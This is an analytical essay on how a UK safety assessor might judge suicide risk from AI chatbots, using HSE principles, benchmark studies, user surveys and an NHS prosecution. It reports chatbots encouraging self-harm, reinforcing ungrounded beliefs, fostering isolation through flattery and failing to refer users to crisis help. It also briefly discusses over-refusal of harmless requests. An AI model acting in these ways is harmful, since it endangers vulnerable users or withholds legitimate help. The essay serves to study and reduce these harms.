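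Five or more harmful marks appeared in 77% of conversations with the companion chatbot Replika and in 85% to 93% of those with three Character.AI characters. Among the general chatbots, the rate was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. The companion chatbots also referred users to crisis help far less often than the general ones. When the character moved from thinking to planning, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Recognising the danger, which Grok did in 85% of its conversations, did not make its replies safe.

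A looser count, of conversations with at least one harmful mark, gives 48% for GPT-5.5 and 47% for Claude Sonnet 5, but even rare grading errors could inflate it. The grader checks twenty replies for nine behaviours, which makes 180 checks per conversation. If it wrongly marked only 0.3% of them, about 42% of safe conversations would have at least one harmful mark. The five-mark count is less sensitive to such errors. Six experts checked the definitions of the behaviours, but not GPT-5.4's marking.

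Bentley and colleagues checked the AI grader for a test called VERA-MH. They simulated 90 conversations with three general chatbots, and three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and the main AI grader.

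That is good agreement for this field, but the four AI graders caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians placed in the most harmful category. The main grader still arrived at almost the right total, 22% harmful against the clinicians' 24%, because it wrongly marked almost as many replies harmful as it missed. These errors would not cancel out in real traffic, where harmful replies are much rarer and false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, most often over replies that one called best practice and another called potentially very harmful. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so clinicians from elsewhere might have disagreed more.

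Only one of these studies, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), examined real users. It audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and four of its six authors work for Ash's maker. An AI grader flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury, of which Ash's own detector had already caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Although the detector had missed these 80, Ash had still given crisis resources in all but three, which were about self-injury rather than suicide.

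The team also drew 600 conversations at random, in case the grader had missed something. Clinicians found six that involved risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.50%.

That 0.50% is a share of all conversations, most of which involve no risk, whereas f is a share of the people at risk, so it can't be used as f. The random sample contains only six cases involving risk. The chatbot succeeded in all six, but that is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. A rough point estimate is much lower, at 1.5%. If 1% of all 20,000 conversations involved risk, as in the sample, the three known failures came from about 200 conversations.

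The Ash figures measure only a narrow kind of failure, the absence of crisis resources. All 17 chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues passed a similar test at first disclosure. The Ash figures don't show how often a reply gave a crisis number but was poor in every other way. They also come only from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

### Why tests and real traffic disagree

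Failing rates of 97% in one study and 1.5% in another can both be correct. Test designers deliberately choose difficult cases, because a test that every model passes is uninformative. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its tests do not represent average traffic. A provider's failing rate, whether 9% on hard cases or 1% on easy ones, therefore does not establish what share of its suicidal users it fails.

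The tested system may also differ from the product. Researchers often query a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, which can bypass safeguards in the consumer app. Cantor, Huang and colleagues put the same 30 questions to five models by both routes, 100 times each (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). The models directly answered questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% in the apps. A direct answer is not always a failing reply, but it often will be for the riskiest questions.

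The Oxford researchers and Nepal's team both used APIs without the hidden instructions that apps usually add, so their rates may overstate failures in the developers' own apps. They may be about right for a small company's companion chatbot built on someone else's model with nothing added. Across all questions, Gemini was slightly more direct in its app than through the API, so an assessor cannot assume that the app is always safer.

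Simulated users are another weak point. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated them 2.9 out of 5 for realistic communication and noted that they tended to repeat themselves. Their openness about suicidal thoughts matched the designers' instructions in only 37% of ratings. Real users also do things that few test designers would think of. One Ash user had invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the danger was. Ash's detector missed the coded messages, though the model interpreted them correctly.

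*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. A test of 20 turns is too short to capture this drift, so it may miss how companion chatbots do the most damage. Test results also go out of date quickly. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one stopped making referrals sooner.

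Some of these errors make a test score too high and others make it too low, so no standard correction turns the score into a real failing rate. The best remedy is to have clinicians read a random sample of real conversations, as Ash's maker did, but with far more at-risk users in the sample. To put an upper limit of 1% on f, a provider would need about 300 at-risk conversations with no failures. If 1% of all conversations involve risk, a random sample would need about 30,000 conversations to include that many. A provider could reduce the reading by oversampling conversations that a detector has flagged, provided it also samples unflagged ones and weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

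### What users say about harm and benefit

Even a perfect measurement of f would leave h and b unknown. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody has shown that any clinical test of general chatbots predicts what happens to high-risk users. The replies that clinicians mark down may be the ones that hurt people, and there is probably some connection, but the size of the effect is a guess.

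Surveys show that users report both harm and benefit. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* covers a representative poll of 2,000 British adults in October and November 2025. Of the respondents, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Among those users:

- 66% found it beneficial, and 27% felt less alone;
- 21% said it gave useful information about managing suicidal thoughts;
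- 20% said it helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis;
- 11% said they received harmful information about suicide;
- 9% said it triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

Subtracting 9% from 20% does not give the net benefit, because the same person may have reported both, and avoiding "a potential mental health crisis" is not the same as surviving a suicidal one. A more serious problem is that surveys can include people who think a chatbot saved their life but not people whose deaths it contributed to, so they probably lean towards benefit.

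The averages also don't show which users are harmed most. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used chatbots for emotional support. The roughly half who had thought about suicide or wished to be dead in the past year reported the same benefits as the rest, but more harm. The researchers asked about three kinds of bad chatbot behaviour: encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people, and reinforcing an ungrounded belief. Of the respondents without active suicidal thoughts, 44% had experienced at least one of these, compared with 67% of those with such thoughts and 90% of the 21 people who had recently stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

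How often people used the chatbot did not explain the difference. More serious illness may lead a chatbot to give worse replies, bad replies may make people more ill, or people who are very unwell may remember conversations more negatively. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations. The pattern is still a good reason for a provider not to apply an average user's h to its most vulnerable users.

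The same survey casts some doubt on b, at least for the usual kind of good reply. Users whose chatbots suggested professional or crisis help more often were no more likely to contact a professional. Users whose chatbots suggested talking to a friend or relative were more likely to contact someone they trusted. These are only correlations, but a provider should not assume that every crisis number it displays has prevented some harm.

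A reply can also help or harm a person by changing where else they seek support. In a survey for the charity Mind, 60% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year had done so instead of seeking more formal support. The alternative may have been nothing for the 18% of that group who could not get formal support, and a doctor for the 31% who preferred the chatbot. The same reply could therefore have a positive b for one person and a negative b for another.

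Controlled studies could in principle settle the matter, and a few have begun to address related questions. Peart and colleagues describe a four-week randomised study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. But people who were already lonely may have used it more, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the word "randomised" suggests. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, those assigned to a deliberately flattering assistant became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. This is better evidence of cause and supports the isolation route, but the outcome is a preference about advice, not self-harm.

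Trials of specialised therapy chatbots have found reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate conditions. But according to Varadarajan and colleagues, these trials tend to exclude people at acute or high risk, who are the people counted in N.

### Why a death after a chat does not settle the cause

Some of the strongest public evidence comes from individual deaths. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a mother describes her 29-year-old daughter, who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The case shows that people can disclose suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot, which is an important hazard. But a single case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. She might have told one of the people close to her, or she might have told nobody, as many people did before chatbots existed.

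Families have alleged in court that chatbots encouraged dependence or contributed to deaths. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several such cases over teenagers' suicides, but a settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

Counting deaths does not help much, because some users of a large service will die by suicide whatever the service does. Cantor and colleagues note that about 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, or roughly 15 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 1,460 of a chatbot's ten million American users would die by suicide each year, or 28 a week, even if the chatbot never changed anyone's risk. If they all used it weekly, almost all of those deaths would follow a recent conversation. Some of the conversations would be about suicide, because people in distress look for someone to talk to.

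By the same arithmetic, if the chatbot raised the rate by 5%, there would be about 73 more deaths a year, and nobody could pick them out of the total by reading transcripts. A provider therefore cannot show that its chatbot is harmless by pointing to an ordinary suicide rate among its users.

Techdirt's opinion piece *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that clinicians often cannot predict suicide even in their own patients, and that about half of those who die by suicide had denied any intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks. It concludes that nobody knows enough about the causes of a suicide to blame a particular conversation. This is a fair objection to confident claims about single cases. But researchers can measure whether something raises the average risk without predicting who will die, just as they can measure the risk of smoking without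 knowing which smokers will get cancer. The article also cites a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. Those reports deserve attention, but nobody knows what would have happened to those users without the chatbot.

Clinicians tend to avoid both extremes. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* treats AI as one part of a patient's surroundings that may ease or worsen existing vulnerabilities, not as an independent cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, likewise treats a patient's chatbot as one of several interacting factors. This fits the chain, because h is above zero if the chatbot makes the harm more likely than it would have been, even if it is not the only or main cause.

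Better evidence will be hard to get. No ethics committee would let researchers give failing replies to suicidal people. An ethically acceptable trial in the general population would need roughly 160,000 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate. Linking chat logs to hospital and death records is more realistic, but researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot or who got different replies. The case report calls for long-term population studies of this kind. They depend largely on providers' cooperation, because providers hold the chat logs.

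### What an assessor may assume in the meantime

British safety practice does not treat an unknown h as zero. In its 2001 framework, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE takes a precautionary approach where there is good reason to think that serious harm could occur but the science is too uncertain to estimate the risk with confidence. That reason can be evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would happen. The harder the likelihood is to estimate, the more weight HSE gives to the severity of the consequences, the worst of which, for a chatbot, is a death.

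The case for assuming harm is strongest for replies that give dangerous information or directly encourage self-harm. The mechanism is plain, and the World Health Organization already advises against detailed descriptions of suicide methods. An assessor can reasonably assume that these replies raise the risk and leave the provider to produce evidence if it disagrees. The case is weaker for a missed sign, because the user may be no worse off than if they had typed nothing, and the harm is mostly a lost chance to help. The evidence on gradual isolation comes from the short experiments and the surveys, which justify monitoring and inexpensive design changes more easily than an expensive overhaul.

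Precaution also applies to safeguards that can cut people off from help, such as ending the chat when a user mentions suicide. b is as uncertain as h, so an assessor who assumes the worst about failing replies cannot also assume that good replies are worthless. A fifth of British chatbot users say they avoided a crisis, and 9% report that a chatbot triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The first figure is weak evidence of benefit, but no weaker than the second is as evidence of harm.

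A provider can make many decisions without knowing the chatbot's net effect. If it can stop its model from encouraging hopeless users to harm themselves without changing the model's good replies, that safeguard removes some of N × f × h and leaves the benefit untouched. The safeguard is worth the same whether or not the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes, so the provider cannot justify refusing it by pointing to the people the chatbot has helped. The provider does need to estimate the total benefit when deciding whether to run the service at all, and the lost benefit when a safeguard would also remove good replies.

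An assessor who has to estimate h should use a range and record the reasons for both ends. If the safeguard is worth having even at the low end, the provider does not need to wait for better science before adopting it. If the decision changes at some value of h within the range, the assessor can ask what evidence the provider has that the true value lies on the favourable side of it.

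## Establish what good practice already requires

An assessor can sometimes find that a provider has done too little without estimating the risk. HSE's inspectors start from good practice. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (HSE, 2003) defines this as the standards for controlling a risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a company applies them properly to a relevant case. Whoever set the standard has already weighed the risk against the cost, so a company that follows it doesn't normally have to do so again, although HSE points out that the legal duty remains.

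Good practice is a minimum. A company may control the risk in some other way, but HSE will want assurance that the result is at least as safe. Where good practice covers only part of the risk, as it may with a new technology, HSE says most decisions about what else to do need only common sense. The company should adopt a cheap measure that would remove a lot of risk, but need not adopt a very expensive one that would remove hardly any. HSE reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for less obvious cases, often in high-hazard industries or where a new technology could have serious consequences.

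When a failure could have severe consequences, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments that failure is unlikely. A chatbot provider that lacks an established safeguard therefore can't easily compensate with a low estimated failure rate, especially since current estimates are unreliable.

### What HSE accepts as good practice

The most authoritative source is an Approved Code of Practice. A company that follows the code does enough to comply with the law on the points it covers. If a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow the relevant part, the court will find the company at fault unless the company can show that it complied with the law another way. HSE also recognises its own guidance as good practice, and it may recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as ISO, and guidance agreed by a trade federation or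 professional institution. An unwritten practice can also qualify if it is well defined and established across an industry.

HSE must be satisfied that the practice takes proper account of risk, cost and technical feasibility, and that it is clear when the practice applies. The practice should also remove hazards or control them at source as far as possible, and rely as little as possible on people following procedures. A model that doesn't encourage self-harm does this better than a notice telling users to ignore bad advice.

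HSE tells its staff that companies should not assume something is good practice just because it is universal in their industry. If every companion chatbot checked ages by asking for a date of birth, a provider could not defend the method by pointing out that its rivals use it.

HSE is less consistent about standards that only a few companies meet. It tells new recruits not to enforce a high standard just because some firms have adopted it, since those firms may have had their own reasons. But its *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which deals with design, allows inspectors to challenge other companies on whether the higher standard is now, in effect, good practice. HSE also expects a new installation to be no riskier than the best existing ones that do a comparable job. An assessor can reconcile these positions by expecting a provider to explain why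 it has not adopted a rival's safeguard, without treating the rival's example alone as proof of a breach.

The benchmark can rise as techniques improve, safeguards become cheaper, or people learn more about the hazard. It can fall if a hazard turns out to be less dangerous than people thought. HSE accepts that upgrading old equipment to the standard of new equipment may not be reasonably practicable, though the company should still look for a partial upgrade. Chatbot providers have less claim to this allowance than factory owners, because they can often change the software for every user at once. A small company that builds its product on someone else's model may have a better claim, at least for changes to the model.

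### Eleven deaths in Essex

The closest precedent for applying these rules to suicide is HSE's prosecution of a mental health trust in Britain's National Health Service. Cavanagh (2021), in *Regina (Health and Safety Executive) -v- Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust*, set out the facts when he sentenced the trust at Chelmsford Crown Court. The trust had pleaded guilty under section 3 of the 1974 Act, admitting that from October 2004 to March 2015 it had not done all that was reasonably practicable to manage the risk from ligature points, which are fixtures that patients can use to take their own lives. Eleven inpatients died in that period, and at least one other survived an attempt. An earlier trust ran the wards at the time, but the prosecuted trust, as its successor, inherited the liability.

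The hazard was well known. A national strategy in 2002 told mental health services to inspect their wards regularly and remove such fixtures, and the authorities later issued many alerts. Between 2004 and 2013, inpatient deaths of this kind in England fell by 56%. Safer wards may not explain the whole fall, but other hospitals were evidently making progress.

The Essex trust had policies, risk committees and yearly safety audits of each ward. But the auditors had no formal training in spotting the hazard, sometimes gave the same danger different ratings on different wards, and repeated the same recommendations year after year. The trust set aside more than £100,000 a year for all patient safety equipment, but sometimes took part of it back. It spent nothing from this budget in 2011 and £29,800 in 2012. In 2015, after outside inspections had drawn attention to the problem, it spent £208,487.

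The trust took years to make a simple repair to one type of fixture. The Department of Health warned hospitals about it in 2006, and the trust's own audit rated it a high risk in 2011. A 20-year-old patient died in November 2012, and the trust's investigation called for a thorough review. The trust installed a safe replacement in July 2015, nine years after the national alert and nearly three years after the death. Its risk manager said the trust had been considering a larger replacement, which would have made the smaller repair a waste of money. That might have justified a short delay, but hardly one of several years.

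In another case, a 2007 audit rated a fixture as low risk and recommended replacing it, but it stayed in place. The trust then altered the furniture in a way that made the fixture more dangerous, without reassessing it. A patient died in December 2008.

Cavanagh accepted that hospitals could not realistically remove the risk entirely and had to balance safety against decent living conditions. He still placed the trust's culpability in the second-highest of four categories because it had fallen far short of recognised standards, failed to make changes after earlier incidents, and let the breaches continue for more than ten years. He found no deliberate breach and no cutting of corners to save money. He held that the trust's systems were not robust enough, rejecting the defence's argument that it had merely failed to follow them well enough. He added that the many patients who came to no harm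 did not prove the systems were robust.

He first set the fine at £4 million. He reduced it to £3.25 million for the trust's cooperation and later improvements, then to £2.25 million because a larger fine would have harmed services to patients. He took off another third for the guilty plea, which left £1.5 million. A commercial chatbot company could not expect the reduction the trust received for providing a public service.

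### How far a chatbot resembles a ward

The trust knew of a hazard and a remedy, received several warnings, and still took years to act. A chatbot provider would be most exposed if it did the same. Test results, complaints and incident reports would serve the same purpose as the ward audits, so a provider that finds a failing in its own tests and leaves it alone has created evidence against itself. Testing less would not protect it, because the trust's poor audits counted as part of its failure. As in the furniture case, a change can make an old weakness more dangerous, so a provider should reassess known weaknesses after introducing a new model, a longer memory or a warmer personality.

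Cavanagh's reasoning about harm would also help a prosecutor. Section 3 requires no proof of injury, but actual harm can raise the fine, and a breach counts as a "significant cause" of that harm if it contributed more than trivially, even if it was not the main cause. Cavanagh thought some deaths were inevitable because the trust exposed so many patients to so many fixtures for so long, although most never attempted suicide. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a service with a million at-risk users, but a reply's part in a death is much less obvious than a fixture's.

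A hospital can also remove dangers from a patient's room and send a nurse to check on the patient. A chatbot provider can do neither in a user's home, so it would be unfair to hold it responsible for as much.

The provider's software processes every message and writes every reply. Hospital staff have to look for dangerous fixtures room by room, but a provider can search its records for a failing and correct it for everyone in one update. This makes a long delay harder to excuse. A short delay may be justified because the provider needs time to test the change. A safe fixture generally stays safe if staff maintain it, while a change to a model may work only some of the time and make other replies worse.

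The case has limited legal weight because the trust pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide which repairs were reasonably practicable, and because sentencing remarks do not bind later courts. The psychiatrists for both sides agreed that hospitals had comprehensive guidance on ligature points, whereas in a chatbot case the assessor first has to establish what the guidance is.

### What could serve as the benchmark for chatbots

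No Approved Code of Practice covers chatbots and suicide, but several organisations have begun to describe what a good chatbot would do. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with 145 partner organisations, held a workshop in March 2026 for more than 50 people, including AI company staff, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The background primer, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), describes clinical practice and what the main developers do, but leaves detailed recommendations for later work. Partnership on AI also says the primer does not represent its partners' views. HSE therefore couldn't recognise it as agreed industry guidance, and a provider can't claim to comply with it.

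The primer is more useful as evidence of what is normal. In February 2026, all but DeepSeek of the six developers that Saltz and Leibowicz compared had public policies on self-harm, and most gave users crisis contacts. In June 2026, Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* reported that most prominent companies were already using a range of interventions. Smaller companies can do this too. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which the company published to comply with California's law, commits its chatbot Pi to acknowledging the user's distress, encouraging them to seek support and directing them to local crisis services from a directory that an outside company supplies.

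All 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested referred users to help. Search engines have offered crisis numbers for more than a decade. Referral after a clear disclosure is therefore well defined and established enough to count as good practice, even without a code of practice.

Clinicians consider showing a crisis number a low bar. A crisis number is not a safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together to list warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Saltz and Leibowicz add that a chatbot that shows a number and ends the conversation may not give adequate support. Clinicians often use a "warm handoff" instead, where one helper puts the person directly in touch with the next. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company did this for users at risk of suicide.

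Clinical guidelines are another possible source, but their authors wrote them for professionals who see patients over time, so someone has to translate them for chatbots. Bentley and colleagues attempted this in the scoring guide for VERA-MH, drawing on clinical guidelines, research and public comments. A chatbot should:

- notice statements that suggest a risk of suicide;
- ask at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed;
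- guide the user to crisis services, professional care and other people;
- be supportive without reinforcing suicidal thinking;
- be open about the limits of an AI.

The guide's most harmful category includes supplying suicide methods, ignoring signs of risk and discouraging people from seeking human help. Bentley and colleagues warn against using the test as a comprehensive certificate of safety. Ordinary care does support the test's requirement for a direct question. Peart and colleagues note that the body that accredits American healthcare organisations requires mental health services to screen patients aged 12 or over for suicidal thoughts with a validated tool.

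Charities and people with experience of suicidal thoughts make overlapping demands. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls for baseline protections that block information about lethal means, coaching in secrecy, and simulated intimacy involving minors. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support*, Harris, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recommend building in breaks and suggest a banner or link to mental health resources that appears even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide.

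In its policy briefing *AI Chatbots* (2026), the suicide prevention charity Samaritans goes further and proposes keeping emotionally responsive companions away from children altogether. For adults, it would limit simulated relationships to practising particular skills, such as communication, and rule out simulated friendship, romance or therapy. It also asks Ofcom to publish dedicated guidance on chatbots, which might fill the gap that the primer leaves.

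The proposal for adults would in effect abolish the companion chatbot. HSE says it could not reject a design if the essence of a business depended on it, and would instead ask how to reduce the design's risks. HSE considers such cases rare, but simulated friendship is surely the essence of a companion chatbot. An assessor applying HSE's approach would therefore look at milder limits for adults, unless the risk was too high to accept whatever the benefits. The proposal for children leaves the adult business intact, and Character.AI has already removed the chat function from its service for under-18s.

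### Four companion services against that baseline

*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published by the Australian regulator eSafety in March 2026, examines Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety had required them to explain how they protected children between July and September 2025. From a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, eSafety estimates that about 200,000 Australian children have used an AI companion.

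Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis or mental health support when self-harm was detected in their messages. This clearly falls below the baseline. It looks much like Essex on a smaller scale, because the hazard was obvious and the remedy was long established and widely used. A provider would struggle to argue that showing a crisis contact was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

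None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age, and eSafety rejected this even though it was common to all four. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and neither had checked all its models for weaknesses. Having no such staff is difficult to defend, but it is harder to say how far the two fell below good practice on staffing, because nobody has set a standard for the number of moderators per user.

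The companies' later conduct also counts against them. After eSafety's notices, Nomi reported that it had introduced or planned ways to detect self-harm material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Glimpse.AI (Nomi) compliance* (2026). Chai reported that it had begun or planned to redirect messages linked to certain harms in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research (Chai) compliance* (2026). If a company can make or plan such changes within months of a regulator's notice, they were probably practicable before it. However, these are the companies' own reports, and any changes that are only planned do not yet protect users.

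Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. eSafety welcomed both moves, but Samaritans warns that users who have become attached to a chatbot may suffer if it suddenly disappears. A provider that closes a service or shuts out a group of users should account for the risks of doing so and plan support for the people losing access.

The findings describe the services in the third quarter of 2025, before Australia's codes on age-restricted material and the Californian and New York laws took effect. They do not show that the companies broke those rules or how the services behave now.

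### Where clinicians disagree

Experts who agree that a chatbot must respond to a suicidal user may still disagree about whether a particular reply is good. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, including potential harm, correctness and empathy. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide and practised together for 90 minutes first. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. Replies to suicidal users were among the most disputed.

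Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different ideas of good care. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could fail because the person might close the chat and never try again. A third wanted attention to the user's culture and an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies two points out of five for making their limits clear. When the first psychiatrist gave a reply four points on that quality, the third almost always gave it two, so the average of the three psychiatrists' scores represents neither view.

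The study had only three raters, chosen for their different backgrounds, and each reply answered a single invented message. The agreement score also falls when replies are similar in quality, because raters then have fewer differences to agree on. On average, the psychiatrists' ratings were only about half a point from the mean of the three. Ratings of replies to suicidal users were about 0.14 points further apart than ratings of replies about ADHD, the least disputed topic, which is a real but small difference.

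The clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed far better, at 0.77, compared with an overall figure of 0.15 on a similar statistic for Jafari and colleagues. Sharing an employer may have helped the VERA-MH clinicians agree. Their form probably helped too, because it broke each judgement into specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety. It is easier to agree on whether a chatbot did something than on how well it did it. However, clinicians can apply a scoring guide consistently even if it measures the wrong things.

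Good practice for chatbots is therefore likely to settle first on specific acts. Questions of tone, such as how firmly to press someone who has refused help, may stay open for much longer. Disagreement of this kind is normal in psychiatry and does not excuse a provider from the parts that are settled. Where practice varies, HSE's inspectors apply whatever good practice exists and judge the rest by the principles of good design. They favour starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest only if the company can show that the first is not reasonably practicable. On the evidence up to December 2026, an assessor could sort the main candidates like this:

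| Measure | Standing | If the provider lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to supply dangerous information or encourage self-harm | Good practice | It falls below the minimum |
| Giving crisis contacts after a clear disclosure | Good practice | It falls below the minimum unless it has something at least as safe |
| Asking directly about safety when a user shows signs of risk | Strong clinical support, but chatbots do it unevenly | It should explain how else it recognises danger |
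| Keeping children off companion chatbots | Emerging, with support from Samaritans and one large service | It should explain why its own protections are as good |
| Putting the user directly in touch with a person | Established in clinics, but not among chatbot developers | Weigh the cost against the risk |
| Ending simulated friendship for adults | A proposal from Samaritans | Consider milder limits first |

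## Judge the safeguards inside the conversation

Good practice settles only a few of the things a chatbot should do for a user at risk. For any other safeguard, an assessor has to ask how it works, what evidence supports it, what burdens it places on users and the provider, and whether the provider could defend leaving it out. A provider may have to adopt a cheap safeguard even if the evidence for it is weak, but the evidence needs to be stronger for one that is expensive or could drive some users away from help.

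### Training the replies

To train a model's replies, the developer writes a guide describing the signs of suicide risk and what good and bad replies look like. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model replies to practice conversations, people or software score the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies or rated the model's. Anthropic bases its scores on people's feedback and on material it generates from its view of how its model, Claude, should behave.

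A developer can also steer the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Rewriting this prompt takes far less work than retraining the model, and a company that builds on someone else's model can do it too.

Both developers reported large gains in 2025. OpenAI's automated grader rated the updated GPT-5 91% compliant with the company's guide on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. Failures fell by about three-fifths, from 23% to 9%. On another set of hard cases, about intent to self-harm, OpenAI reported a smaller rise for the same update, from 87.4% to 93.3%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

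In Anthropic's tests of conversations with several messages, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The company also had newer models take over partway through real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, as if they had written the earlier replies. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

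Scores have not risen steadily since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with those models in July, gives two self-harm scores for each recent model. For the first, OpenAI grades the final reply in difficult conversations based on real use. For the second, it measures the share of replies that follow its policy in long conversations with a simulated user, whose messages change with the model's answers.

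| Model | Hard cases from real use | Long simulated chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.4% | 90.5% |

In the long chats, Sol, the flagship model, broke the policy in 14.4% of its replies, about six times as often as GPT-5.4. The cheaper Terra did much better. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had improved on Sol in this test and in conversations where the danger is apparent only from context, but Astra may still do worse than GPT-5.4.

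In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. Results for the later Mythos 5.1 were mixed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the system prompt again helped. A business that builds a companion chatbot on one of these models does not get claude.ai's prompt, so it has to write and test its own.

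### What a developer's score can prove

These scores measure how well a model follows rules its developer wrote, on cases the developer chose, usually as judged by a grader the developer built. They are not good evidence that fewer users have died. If the rules are wrong, a model that follows them perfectly will repeat the mistake. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a 91% score cannot mean that clinicians would approve of 91% of the replies.

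The choice of test cases also distorts comparisons between models. OpenAI describes its offline tests as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. Developers fill such tests with cases that existing models get wrong. A new model with different weaknesses may therefore score better without being safer overall, and a test updated with the new model's failures will favor the old one.

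Live measurements come closer to what users experience. After the October 2025 changes, OpenAI estimated that replies in real traffic that fell short of its self-harm guide had dropped by 65%. Before releasing Sol, it also replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write the last reply. It found only two significant changes from GPT-5.5 in the rate of disallowed content, neither in self-harm. This gives some reassurance about ordinary use. However, a random sample of conversations contains few users in crisis, and GPT-5.5 had also scored poorly in the long simulated chats.

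Even if a chatbot really does give fewer failing replies, this prevents only the harm those replies would have caused, and nobody has measured how much that is. A worsening score is more useful to an assessor than an improving one, because it identifies a specific weakness that the provider knows about. The provider should be able to say what it did in response, which the hospital trust in Essex could not do.

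The burden of training seems modest. Developers must pay for clinicians' time and repeated testing, and users lose out if the model becomes too cautious to discuss suicide in a history essay or a novel. In 2025, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on the subject. A company that develops its own model could hardly defend leaving self-harm out of its training. A company that rents a model may be unable to retrain it, but it can choose which model to rent. Because models can differ as much as Sol and Terra do, it should have a reason for its choice other than general ability.

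### Refusing the details without refusing the person

A chatbot should refuse to supply dangerous information, but someone who says they want to die may not be asking for any. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model treats such a disclosure like a dangerous request.

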